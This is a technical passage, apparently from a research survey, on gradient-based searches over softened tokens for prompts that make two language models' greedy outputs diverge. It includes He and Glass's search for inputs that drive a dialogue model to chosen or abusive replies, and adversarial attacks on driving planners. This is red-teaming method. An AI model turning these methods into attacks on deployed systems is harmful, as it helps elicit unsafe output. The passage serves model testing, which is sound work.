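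A weaker guarantee holds even when tokens tie for the top logit. Ji and colleagues show that the softmax maximises the average logit plus τ times the entropy. It must therefore do at least as well on this sum as putting all the weight on the top token, which gives the top logit and zero entropy. Since entropy never exceeds ln V, the average logit under the softmax is at most τ ln V below the top one, so the softmax favours tokens with logits close to the top. This would be enough for many optimisation problems but not for this one, because two tokens with nearly equal logits can start completely different sentences.

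### From one step to a whole search

The bound covers only one of the many steps in a relaxed rollout. Let R be the largest distance between any two token embeddings. The first soft token is then within R(1 − p_1) of the greedy token's embedding. Because the network is continuous, a small enough error in its input changes the next logits only slightly. The top token stays the same if every logit moves by less than half the margin. Repeating this argument for each step shows that, for a real prompt with no ties along the greedy path, there is a temperature below which the relaxed rollout has the same top token as greedy decoding at every step of the response.

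The argument doesn't give that temperature. It depends on how strongly an error at one step affects the next, which experiments have to measure.

A search also compares prompts with each other. There are finitely many real prompts of a given length, so if none of them produces a tie, one of them has the smallest margin. A low enough temperature then makes the surrogate accurate on every prompt at once. If the divergence is bounded, the surrogate's best real prompt is also a best prompt under greedy decoding. But this guarantee has little practical value, because the smallest margin among 10^47 prompts could be tiny.

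For relaxed prompts, the surrogate may not converge uniformly to the greedy objective as the temperature goes to zero. Suppose two real prompts lead to different first tokens. Any continuous path of blends between them contains a point where the top two logits are equal. The greedy objective can jump there, while the surrogate stays smooth, and continuous functions can't converge uniformly to a function with a jump. When the objective does jump, the surrogate is badly wrong for some blends near the tie at every temperature.

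Rastegar gets a more useful result by averaging over inputs. If the share of inputs with a margin below t is at most C·t^α for some constants C and α, the difference between the soft and hard training losses is at most a constant times τ^α. In well-behaved cases α = 1, so halving the temperature τ halves the bound. Rastegar's main conclusion is that the error depends on both the temperature and how much of the input distribution lies within roughly τ of a tie.

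This is reassuring for training, where the inputs come from a fixed distribution. But a prompt search generates its inputs by following a gradient that is largest near ties, so it could easily spend most of its time in the region that Rastegar's theorem assumes is small.

### What a low temperature costs in gradient

The gradient through a softmax depends on the slope p(1 − p)/τ. With two tokens, its values at a margin of 2 and at a tie are:

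| Temperature | Weight on the loser, margin 2 | Slope, margin 2 | Slope at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000002 | 2.5 |

As the temperature τ falls, the slope grows without limit at a tie, where it equals 1/(4τ), and shrinks exponentially away from one. The standard 16-bit floating-point format rounds a slope of 2 × 10^−8 to zero unless the software rescales it first.

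*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves the general version, that for a vocabulary of any size, a change in the logits changes the softmax weights by at most 1/(2τ) times as much. The constant can't be improved, because the ratio gets arbitrarily close to it when two tokens share almost all the weight equally. (It is twice the tie slope in the table because raising one logit and lowering the other moves the weights twice as fast.) Many earlier papers had assumed a constant twice as large. An upper bound on the gradient is mainly useful for choosing step sizes, though, and the usual problem in a low-temperature search is that gradients are too small.

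For two tokens, the accuracy and the gradient are directly linked. Call the loser's weight ε. Solving for the temperature and substituting gives

slope = ε(1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε) / m.

With a margin of 2, the gradient is 0.023 at an error of 1% and 0.0035 at an error of 0.1%, so reducing the error by a factor of ten reduces the gradient by almost a factor of seven. The gradient is greatest when the temperature τ is about 0.65 times the margin, where the lower-scoring token still has 18% of the weight. No value of τ gives both a nearly hard choice and a strong gradient at the same prompt.

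Lowering the temperature also concentrates the gradient on fewer prompts. The lower-scoring of the two tokens has more than 1% of the weight only if their logits are within 4.6τ of each other. If the logit difference were spread evenly from −5 to 5 across prompts, 92% of prompts would meet this condition at τ = 1, 9% at τ = 0.1 and under 1% at τ = 0.01, with the rest on a plateau.

One common response is annealing, which starts the search at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. The high temperature provides a gradient early in the search, and the surrogate becomes more accurate as the temperature falls. But by the time the surrogate is accurate enough to reveal a bad early move, the gradient may be too small to correct it.

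### Divergence and flips can rank prompts differently

A search needs the surrogate to rank prompts correctly, as well as to match its own low-temperature limit. As with models A, B and C, a smooth measure can rank prompts wrongly, but lowering the temperature eventually corrects the ranking.

Suppose there are two candidate prompts and two possible tokens. On prompt A, model P gives the tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and model Q gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The greedy choice flips. On prompt B, P gives 0.9 and 0.1 and Q gives 0.55 and 0.45, so both models choose the same token. Those are the probabilities at τ = 1, and dividing the underlying logits by lower temperatures gives:

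| Temperature | KL, prompt A (flip) | KL, prompt B (no flip) | Total variation, A | Total variation, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.293 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.126 | 0.197 | 0.119 |
| 0.05 | 0.304 | 0.018 | 0.380 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 3.86 | almost 0 | 0.964 | almost 0 |

At τ = 1 the KL divergence on prompt B is more than 300 times as large as on the only prompt where the greedy outputs differ, so a search that maximises KL would discard the latter. The order reverses at a temperature of about 0.09 for KL and 0.12 for total variation. For prompts with other margins, it would reverse at different temperatures.

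Total variation eventually becomes an exact indicator of a flip. *Direct Alignment of Draft Model for Speculative Decoding with Chat-Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2024) uses the identity

total variation = 1 − Σ min(P(y), Q(y)),

where the sum is the overlap between the two distributions. As τ falls, each distribution puts all its weight on its own top token. The overlap goes to 1 if the models have the same top token and to 0 if they don't, so total variation goes to 0 or 1. The margin bound controls how close it gets. If each model has at most 1% of its weight off its top token, total variation is at most 0.01 when the tokens match and at least 0.98 when they differ.

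The KL divergence has no such upper bound. When P puts nearly all its weight on token a and Q's most likely token is b, the KL from P to Q is roughly −log Q(a), which is about (z_Q(b) − z_Q(a))/τ. On prompt A the logit difference is 0.04, so the KL is close to 0.04/τ at low temperature. As τ approaches 0, τ × KL converges to z_Q(b) − z_Q(a). KL therefore ranks flips by the size of this difference, while total variation is nearly the same for all of them.

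At low temperature, total variation and KL both have near-zero gradients before a flip. After a flip, the gradient of total variation is near zero again, but KL has a gradient of order 1/τ, and following it strengthens the existing disagreement.

Speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a large target model checks them, offers some evidence on the same question. Under greedy decoding, the target model accepts a proposed token only if it gives that token the highest probability, so every flip is a rejection. The mathematics is the same as in a divergence search, although the aim is the opposite, since engineers want as few flips as possible.

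*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) works out the smallest KL divergence at which the greedy choices can differ. The cheapest way to dislodge P's top token is for Q to share the probability of the top two tokens equally between them. If those probabilities are p_1 and p_2, the threshold comes to

p_1 ln(2p_1/(p_1 + p_2)) + p_2 ln(2p_2/(p_1 + p_2)).

On prompt A the threshold is 0.0002, and the actual KL is four times as large, so a flip is possible. On prompt B the threshold is 0.368, and the KL of 0.293 is too small to allow a flip. Ranking the prompts by raw KL therefore puts them in the wrong order, but comparing each KL with its own threshold gives the right answer for both.

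A KL below the threshold rules out a flip, but a KL above it does not guarantee one. If P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 while Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL is 0.49, thousands of times the threshold, yet the top token stays the same. The threshold is better suited to ruling out prompts than to scoring them, because it is close to zero when P is almost undecided, and a search that maximised the ratio of KL to threshold would probably favour those prompts.

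*TVP* (2026) reports results for draft models trained on different divergences and then decoded greedily. The paper notes that total variation determines the acceptance rate under sampling but not under greedy decoding. The average accepted length was 4.780 tokens for total variation and 4.773 for KL in fine-tuning, and 4.864 and 4.964 respectively in pretraining. A mixture of the two did better than either in both cases. These differences are only a few per cent, and training a draft model to agree with its target is rather different from searching for a prompt, but the results are a reason not to assume that total variation is the best training signal for greedy output just because it has the right limit.

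The shape of the total variation gradient is one possible explanation. *LK Losses* (2026), another paper on training draft models, points out that this gradient gives a token the same signal whether its probability is slightly too low or far too low, whereas the KL gradient reflects the size of the error. The total variation gradient is also tiny for an untrained draft model that spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, because it shrinks roughly in proportion to the vocabulary size. With two fully trained models, the missing information about error size would still matter, but the tiny gradient shouldn't be much of a problem.

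### Bias and variance of the gradient estimators

The choice between a plain softmax, the Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator usually depends on the bias and variance of their gradient estimates. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true gradient. Variance measures how much individual estimates scatter around that average.

Under greedy decoding, the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The literature on these estimators uses a different target, the gradient of the average score when the model samples its tokens. Unbiasedness in this sense applies to sampling and does not directly guarantee anything about greedy output.

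Computing that gradient exactly requires the score of every possible token, as Wang and Bui explain. For a single response token that means 50,000 runs of the rest of the calculation. REINFORCE, an older method from reinforcement learning, avoids this by sampling. It draws a token y, computes its score f(y), and uses

f(y) · ∂ log p(y)/∂z

as the estimate. Tokens that score well become more likely. The method never differentiates f, so it needs no soft tokens and works even if f is a real greedy rollout scored by a discrete measure. Its average is exactly right.

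REINFORCE estimates of the gradient vary widely from draw to draw. Suppose two tokens have a margin of 2, and the score is 0 for the top token and 1 for the runner-up. The exact gradient with respect to the runner-up's logit is 0.105, but a REINFORCE estimate is 0.88 in 12% of draws and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.29. It would take about 740 draws to reduce the standard error of the average to a tenth of the gradient. If the scores were 10 and 11 instead, the exact gradient would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 3.5. Subtracting a constant from the scores removes that extra noise and is the simplest example of a control variate. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) describes the variance of REINFORCE as prohibitive without careful use of control variates.

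The relaxed estimators need a score for blends as well. Let r be the weight on the runner-up and suppose the score is r³, which agrees with the real scores at r = 0 and r = 1 but stays low for most blends. The estimators then give:

| Estimator | Average estimate (exact value 0.105) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.105 | 0.29 |
| Plain softmax, τ = 1 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.049 | 0.09 |
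| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.44 |
| Straight-through, τ = 1 | 0.038 | 0.10 |
| Straight-through with Gumbel noise, τ = 0.1 | 0.142 | 0.85 |

The plain softmax has no variance because it involves no randomness. Its bias comes entirely from the curvature of the score. If the score were r instead of r³, the plain softmax would give exactly 0.105. A language model's response to blended embeddings is not linear, but how far it departs from linear has to be measured.

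The two Gumbel-softmax rows show a trade-off between bias and variance. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains that the bias arises because the estimator is unbiased for the relaxed objective, which differs from the objective with real tokens. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) measured the trade-off in simulations of many interacting individuals, where low temperatures produced extreme variability and τ = 0.5 was the best compromise. That value is specific to those simulations, and Denamganaï and Subr's measurements on a language model did not show the same trade-off.

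The straight-through version with Gumbel noise dates from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). Its average in the table is too high, and lowering the temperature τ increases the error. As τ approaches zero, the average converges to 0.157, which is 1.5 times the exact gradient. The forward pass uses only real tokens, so the estimate depends on the slope of the score at r = 0 and at r = 1, and for r³ the average of those two slopes is larger than the actual difference between the scores. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, proves that this kind of bias need not vanish as the temperature falls. It also finds that the bias of plain soft embeddings fades as the model becomes more certain. This holds in the r³ example, but the gradient itself fades too, and the plain softmax misses a growing share of it.

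Reducing the bias of the straight-through estimator tends to increase its variance. Wang and Bui compared it with ReinMax, which uses a more accurate approximation of the difference in score between tokens. In one of their small generative models, the standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They combined ReinMax with other techniques to reduce the variance.

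For a divergence search, REINFORCE is worth considering as a check on the other estimators, because it is the only one that gives the right average without any assumption about blends. But it can reinforce a disagreement only after the model has sampled one. If the disagreement has a probability of one in a million, most searches would never sample it.

### Does the gradient point towards a flip?

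A search can tolerate a biased gradient if the gradient points in a useful direction. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, claim to prove that theirs does. They study planners for self-driving cars that score a fixed list of candidate trajectories and follow the one with the highest score. Their method replaces that choice with a softmax-weighted average of all the candidates, which they call a faithful gradient surrogate. The average has the same structure as a soft token, with trajectories in place of embeddings.

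Their proposition has three parts, which need to be judged separately.

The average trajectory does converge to the selected one as the temperature falls, as claimed, provided there is no tie. This is the limit given at the start of this section.

They also claim that the gradient exists and is non-zero at every positive temperature. The proof establishes that it exists, because the softmax is smooth, but not that it is non-zero, and there are counterexamples. Suppose a planner can swerve left, go straight or swerve right, with sideways positions of −1, 0 and 1. "Straight" has a logit of 1, and some change to the camera image raises the logits of both swerves equally from 0. The softmax-weighted average position stays at 0, so its gradient in that direction is zero, even though the planner swerves once the two logits pass 1.

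The third part, which is the one that matters for a search, is that the surrogate gradient "is aligned with the true adversarial direction". The paper explains this to mean that changes which push the average trajectory towards danger also "tend to" switch the selection to a dangerous candidate. The proof has no step for this part. It ends with the observation that the gradient gives the most weight to candidates that are both probable and different from the average. That is a sensible reason to expect some alignment, but it does not prove it, and alignment fails in the swerving example.

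It is possible to say more exactly when the claim holds. Return to tokens, and let f be the objective as a function of one soft token. When the temperature is low and there is a single clear runner-up, the gradient through that soft token is approximately

(p_2/τ) · [∇f(e_1) · (e_2 − e_1)] · ∇(z_2 − z_1),

where e_1 and e_2 are the embeddings of the top token and the runner-up. The last factor is the direction in prompt space that closes the margin fastest, which is exactly the direction a search for a flip should want. The first factor is positive but exponentially small. Everything depends on the sign of the bracket. It is the slope of the objective at the current token in the direction of the runner-up, and a search needs it to have the same sign as the actual difference f(e_2) − f(e_1).

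With two candidates and an objective that rises steadily from one to the other, the signs always agree and the claim is true. In other cases they can disagree. For example, the objective 2r² − r, where r is the weight on the runner-up, is 0 for the top token and 1 for the runner-up, so a flip would improve it. But the objective falls before it rises, so gradient ascent starting near r = 0 increases the margin and moves away from the flip.

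A related theorem in *Off the Rails* draws the wrong conclusion from a limit on how fast the planner's scores can change. The paper concludes that any change to the internal features above a certain size is enough to switch the selection, but the limit can only show that smaller changes are not enough. Larger changes may or may not be enough, depending on their direction.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, are more careful with a similar problem, in which paraphrasing a financial text changes a classifier's verdict. They replace the classifier with its linear approximation near the original text. Within that approximation, a flip is possible exactly when the margin is smaller than the largest change in score the allowed paraphrases can produce, and they claim this only locally. They also separate the continuous problem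 from the search over real paraphrases. Finding a paraphrase that flips the verdict proves that a flip is possible, but a failed search rules one out only if the candidates cover the neighbourhood closely enough. The same limit applies to a divergence search that finds nothing.

The driving paper supports its approach with experiments. Bouzidi and colleagues compared the direction of their gradient with that of a separately constructed collision loss, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages were 0.354 and 0.502 on two driving logs, against −0.017 and −0.065 for an earlier method. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as a camera image would have a similarity very close to 0, so the agreement is substantial. But the collision loss was also smooth, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the gradient aligns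 with actual changes in the selected trajectory. Better evidence is that their changes to the images altered which trajectories the planners selected.

That success is only partly relevant to prompts. A camera image can change by tiny amounts, so the result never needs rounding. The planner also makes only one choice from a list, while a language model makes a new choice at every token.

Testing the surrogate's gradient directly on language models would take little compute. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) describes such a test for the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The researchers nudge the parameters forwards and backwards along the estimated direction and compare the real objective at the two points, using the same random noise both times to reduce variance. For greedy decoding, the nudges would have to be large enough to cross a tie between the top two tokens, because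 smaller ones leave the output unchanged. Researchers could then record how often a step along the surrogate's gradient flips a token, compared with a random step of the same length.

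## Experiments on how language models process blended tokens

The margin bound limits how much weight a soft token gives to tokens other than the top one. Only experiments can determine how strongly that remaining weight affects the network's next prediction.

The relevant experiments come from research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a method called Soft Thinking, these models pass soft tokens from step to step instead of words, in the hope that blending will let them follow several lines of thought at once. This is the same as a relaxed rollout, except that no gradient is computed. None of these experiments involved prompt search, so applying their results to it is an inference.

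### What an average would look like

A model that receives a blend of two tokens could respond as if it had received only the token with more weight, give an average of its responses to each token alone, or do neither.

Predictions for two tokens can also be averaged either as probabilities or as logits, with different results. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 after token A and 0.5 after token B, with "no" taking the rest. For an equal blend, averaging the probabilities gives 0.745, while averaging the logits and then applying the softmax gives 0.91. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, points out that a network that carried the blend perfectly linearly to its last layer would produce 0.91. Even an ideal network would therefore not average the probabilities.

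### Soft tokens in ordinary generation

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B working on competition mathematics problems. For each step, they ran the model on the soft token, on its top token alone and on its second-ranked token alone, then compared the next-token predictions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the soft-token predictions clustered near zero for the top token and was often close to its maximum for the second-ranked token.

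Most of those soft tokens were barely blends, so the result is weaker evidence for the top token's dominance than it appears. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) measured the entropy of the blending weights in the same model and found an average of 0.18 nats, about what a 96% to 4% split between two tokens would give. *SeLaR* (Fu and Luo, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, where one token dominated at most steps and a small share of steps had several serious candidates.

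Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also replaced one soft token at a time with its top token, leaving the earlier soft tokens in place. The internal states of QwQ-32B before and after the swap had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. But a swap makes little difference when the two inputs are already nearly the same, so experiments that force the weights to be balanced are more informative.

### Balanced blends

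Wu and colleagues picked steps where the top two tokens led to very different predictions, and blended them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate layers to show the top predictions at each layer. In the first two or three layers, the blend's top predictions increasingly overlapped with those of both tokens. In later layers, the overlap with the heavier token's predictions became complete before the last layer, while the overlap with the lighter token's predictions shrank.

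Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave 3, 10 or 15 candidate tokens equal weight. The internal states in the middle layers still ended up close to those for the model's own top choice. Because the weights were equal, the surrounding text presumably determined which token the states resembled. If so, the token with the most weight in a blend may not be the one that determines the response.

Backour blended three words with obvious colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", into one vector that was half the first word and a quarter each of the others. Backour then asked the model to name the colour of what the vector stood for. Averaging the three predictions would give "red" a probability of 50%, but the actual figure was 99.5% over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question. Backour also tried 325 three-way blends on two models. Nearly all produced an almost pure colour, with abrupt changes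 at narrow boundaries.

A larger test used 1,000 questions with two-word blends, such as "whale" and "atom" in a question about size. Backour located the internal state for each blend on the line between the states for the two real words, and compared its position with the weight that went in. A preservation score of 1 means that the two always match, and 0 means that the network switches abruptly from one word to the other at equal weights. Backour ran the same test on untrained networks with the same architecture and random weights. At the final layer, some of the scores were:

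| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

The architecture causes some of the distortion and training adds much more. Larger models come closer to switching abruptly from one token to the other as the blend changes, which is a problem for scaling up search methods developed on small models.

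These experiments may overstate the collapse in a relaxed response. Backour chose pairs of words with clearly different answers, whereas the uncertain soft tokens that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined tended to mix prepositions or punctuation marks. But Backour's blends are in the prompt, so the results are at least as relevant to relaxed prompts as to relaxed responses. The experiments don't cover the start of a search where all 50,000 tokens have equal weight, which is a much more extreme blend than any of these.

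### Evidence for averages and in-between answers

Some older models seem to average the outputs they would give for each token in a blend. *Superposed Decoding* (2024) introduced a way to write several drafts of a text in a single run by blending the drafts' latest tokens. Shen, Fan and colleagues fed Llama-2-7B blends of three tokens and compared its output with the weighted average of its outputs for the separate tokens. The mean cosine similarity was at least 0.6 for the first ten steps, after which the match was too poor for their method.

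A similarity of 0.6 is only moderate. The test also can't distinguish averaging from following the top token when one draft has most of the weight, because the weighted average is then almost the same as the top token's output.

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and asked whether the result was red. As the weight moved from apples to bananas, Llama 3's answer changed gradually from "yes" to "no". Asked for the most common colour of the blended fruit, Llama 3 and several other models answered "green" for blends in the middle, rather than red or yellow. Marro and colleagues interpret this as knowledge of a fruit between the two.

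A simpler explanation is that the model may be doing something close to averaging the logits for the two fruits, which could produce the answer "green" without any concept of an apple-banana. Both fruits can be green, so suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives red, green and yellow probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 for apples, and 0.02, 0.28 and 0.70 for bananas. Averaging the probabilities leaves red and yellow tied at 0.36, ahead of green at 0.28. Averaging the logits and converting back to probabilities gives green 0.54 and the other two 0.23 each, because green is the only colour that is reasonably likely for both fruits.

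Blending tokens can cause problems for a prompt search because the model may favour a token after a blend that it would not pick after either real word. A surrogate could then count that token as a disagreement between two models.

### How training produces the collapse

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the collapse to next-token training, which rewards a model for committing to one token. They fed equal-weight blends of random tokens to Pythia-1B checkpoints from different stages of training. The entropy of the final prediction started near its maximum and fell gradually during training.

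This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an untrained network gives a nearly uniform prediction after real tokens too, and training sharpens predictions in general. Backour's comparison is more convincing because it measures where a blend falls between its two components rather than how confident the output is.

Transformers can learn to represent several options at once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on puzzles that required finding a path through a network. The models passed their internal states, rather than soft tokens, from step to step, and assigned substantial probability to several possible next nodes. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of the puzzles with these intermediate steps and 13.8% without them.

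Deeper models relied on the steps less. With total parameters held at about 15 million, a 12-layer model scored 72.4% with the steps and 70.0% without them. A pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned on a version of the task scored 99.0% either way, so it had apparently learned a shortcut. The results for pretrained models are the relevant ones, because a divergence search uses frozen models that learned from ordinary text.

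### How feedback amplifies a lead

Blends can collapse even in a network that handles them perfectly, because a relaxed rollout feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Backour derives this from a model with two competing branches.

Let w be the weight on A in the current soft token, and let u = 2w − 1, so that u is 1 for pure A, 0 for an equal blend and −1 for pure B. After a real A, the next logit for continuing with A exceeds the logit for continuing with B by some amount Δ_A. After a real B, the difference is Δ_B. Define

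L = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2 and b = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2.

L measures how strongly each branch favours its own continuation, and b is any preference for A that both branches share. If the network averages logits exactly, the difference after a blend is

wΔ_A + (1 − w)Δ_B = b + Lu.

The softmax turns this into a new weight on A of 1/(1 + exp(−(b + Lu))). Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives the next value of u:

u(t+1) = tanh((b + Lu(t))/2).

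When b is zero, an equal blend stays equal. For a blend that is slightly off balance, tanh(x) is close to x, so each step multiplies u by about L/2. The threshold is therefore L = 2. Above it, a small lead grows until one branch has nearly all the weight, and below it the lead shrinks towards zero. With L = 4, the winning branch ends up with 98% of the weight, and with L = 8 it gets more than 99.9%. (The second response step in the earlier toy run, with logit gaps of 2 after "yes" and −2 after "no", has L = 2 and b = 0, exactly at the threshold.)

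In real text, L changes at every step. Backour proves that if b is zero and L stays above some value greater than 2, the initial leader keeps its lead, which eventually becomes at least as large as it would if L were constant at that value. If L stays below some value less than 2, the effect of the starting blend shrinks geometrically, so a blend of 70% A and 30% B becomes indistinguishable from one of 30% A and 70% B.

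Dividing the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax divides both L and b by τ, so the threshold becomes L/τ = 2. Starting from a 55% weight on A, with L = 4 and b = 0, the weight on A changes as follows:

| Temperature | L/τ | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.690 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.599 | 0.688 | 0.818 | 0.968 |
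| 2 | 2 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.502 |

Only the temperature at the threshold keeps the blend roughly unchanged. Because L varies from step to step, no fixed temperature would do this for a whole response.

To test whether real models fall above or below the threshold, Backour used Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B to continue each branch greedily for 50 steps, and blended only the final logits. L was mostly above 2, and b was much smaller. Blends that started just above and just below equal weights moved quickly to opposite branches.

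When Backour then varied the temperature, the behaviour changed near L/τ = 2, as predicted. This agreement is not very surprising, because the calculation applied the recursion itself to the measured values of L, so the informative result is the size of L. The experiment excludes the distortion inside the network, so it isolates one cause of collapse and doesn't test a complete relaxed rollout.

### Does a relaxed rollout reproduce greedy text?

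If models mostly follow the top token, Soft Thinking should perform about as well as greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues compared the two on eight mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, and Fu and Luo did so on five mathematics and science benchmarks. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Study | Soft tokens | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wu and colleagues | 72.13 | 71.57 | 78.50 |
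| QwQ-32B | Wu and colleagues | 80.06 | 82.64 | 82.35 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Wu and colleagues | 79.21 | 76.85 | 82.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fu and Luo | 57.53 | 56.05 | 60.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fu and Luo | 76.99 | 75.96 | 79.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fu and Luo | 80.23 | 83.23 | 82.38 |

The soft-token score is closer to the greedy score than to the sampling score for four of the six models. The DeepSeek model fits the prediction best, but although its averages are close, soft tokens scored about five points lower than greedy decoding on one set of competition problems and five points higher on another. QwQ-32B, the source of the million steps of evidence for following the top token, doesn't fit the pattern. Benchmark scores are also an indirect measure, since two quite different texts can reach the same answer.

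Wu and colleagues also joined the top token from each soft step into a text and scored its overlap with the greedy text by the longest shared sequence, as Denamganaï and Subr did. The overlap was much higher than for sampled text, but it fell as responses got longer. This is the most direct evidence here on the relaxation gap in the response, and it suggests that a relaxed rollout tracks greedy decoding at first and then drifts. *CoTS* (2026), another method for reasoning with blends, is designed around the same concern, that repeatedly feeding soft vectors to a frozen model can cause drift and repetitive text.

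Adding Gumbel noise to the soft tokens raised the DeepSeek model's average from 72.13 to 79.55, slightly above its average with ordinary sampling. This is consistent with Gumbel noise being a substitute for sampling rather than for greedy decoding.

### Consequences for a divergence search

When one token is much more likely than the others at a decoding step, the soft token is already close to the greedy token, and a trained network further reduces the influence of the second most likely token. Both effects help the relaxed rollout match the greedy text, but they also weaken the gradient through the second most likely token.

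Suppose the network responds to a blend as if the log of the ratio between the two weights were four times as large. With a margin of 2 and τ = 1, the runner-up has 11.9% of the weight but only as much influence as a linear network would give to a weight of 0.03%. The slope drops from 0.105 to 0.0013, the same as for a softmax at τ = 0.25 followed by a linear network. The effective temperature therefore depends on how strongly the network collapses the blend toward the leading token, as well as on the temperature the researcher sets.

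Raising τ to compensate can cross the threshold in the other direction, so that the first soft token's effect fades. With L = 4 and τ = 4, each step at least halves that effect, leaving no more than a thousandth after ten steps. Two models could begin with different words and later have nearly identical soft tokens, if nothing else separated them. The surrogate would then miss most of the divergence that the first word causes in actual greedy decoding.

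With L = 4 and τ = 1, when the branches are nearly balanced, each step roughly doubles a small lead. It also multiplies the gradient through the soft tokens by the same factor, or by about 32 over five steps. Once one branch dominates, each step multiplies that gradient by 0.17, or by about 0.0001 over five steps. A tiny change in the starting weights can therefore switch the gradient between very large and almost zero.

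This amplification can be useful because it can make the relaxed rollouts of two models disagree clearly when their greedy rollouts do. In the earlier example of a flip, model P gave two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and model Q gave them the reverse, for a KL of only 0.0008. If the two tokens start branches with L = 4 and b = 0, the recursion brings the weights to about 90% and 10% in P after six more steps, and the reverse in Q. But in a four-token response, like those Wichers and colleagues used during their search, the split would reach only 58% to 42%.

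Amplification can also lead to the wrong branch. Suppose L = 4 and b = 0.5, and the first soft token has 40% of its weight on A and 60% on B. Greedy decoding picks B and stays with it, because after a real B, B's logit is 3.5 higher than A's. In the relaxed rollout, the shared preference for A outweighs B's initial lead. The weight on A rises to 43%, 48% and 58% over the next three steps, and reaches 98% after six.

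If this happens in one model but not the other, the surrogate can show a large divergence even when the two greedy responses are identical. Re-testing the rounded prompt with real greedy decoding would catch that error. The same effect can hide a real difference by making the relaxed rollouts similar when the greedy responses differ. Re-testing helps less with this error because the gradient doesn't steer the search toward such prompts.

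## Experiments that relax the prompt and then round it to real tokens

A relaxed prompt must eventually be converted to real tokens, and the conversion can destroy what the search found. Several groups have measured how often this happens by optimising a prompt as continuous numbers, rounding it to tokens and running the model again. Most of them wanted one model to produce a particular text, so we can only infer that their results apply to a divergence search, although the rounding step is the same.

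### A search that lost every solution

In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) ran one of the earliest tests, on a dialogue model trained on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The model was an LSTM, a type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. He and Glass mainly wanted to know whether such models could produce abusive replies, but they tested the search itself on 500 ordinary replies that the model had already given to real messages under greedy decoding. Each reply therefore had a real prompt that produced it.

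Their first search used free embeddings, which can be any vectors, not just averages of word embeddings. It found inputs that made the model produce 95% of the target replies under greedy decoding.

The second search gave every word in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 at each position. To push the weights towards a one-hot vector, it added the penalty

(sum of all weights) − 2 × (largest weight).

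He and Glass added a penalty equal to the sum of the other weights minus the largest one, which is lowest when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. With this penalty, the success rate fell to 63.4%, or 317 replies. They then kept only the word with the largest weight at each position and ran the model again. None of the 317 solutions still worked, and the model went back to giving generic replies.

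In the toy run with "red" and "blue", the surrogate peaked at an equal blend, far from any real prompt. Here the weights were already close to one-hot, so rounding changed the embedding at each position only slightly. But the resulting difference in the network's internal state grew quickly from one word to the next. For example, if rounding adds one unit of error at each of 15 positions and the network amplifies the accumulated error by 20% per word, the final error is 72 units, compared with 15 without amplification.

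### Using the gradient only as a shortlist

He and Glass responded with a method that keeps the prompt made of real words at every step. It takes one position at a time and computes the gradient with respect to that position's one-hot vector, treating it as continuous. It shortlists the 100 words with the highest gradient values, runs the model on each, and keeps a replacement only if it improves the actual score. The search sweeps through all the positions up to 50 times, stops early if a whole sweep brings no improvement, and repeats from ten random starting prompts.

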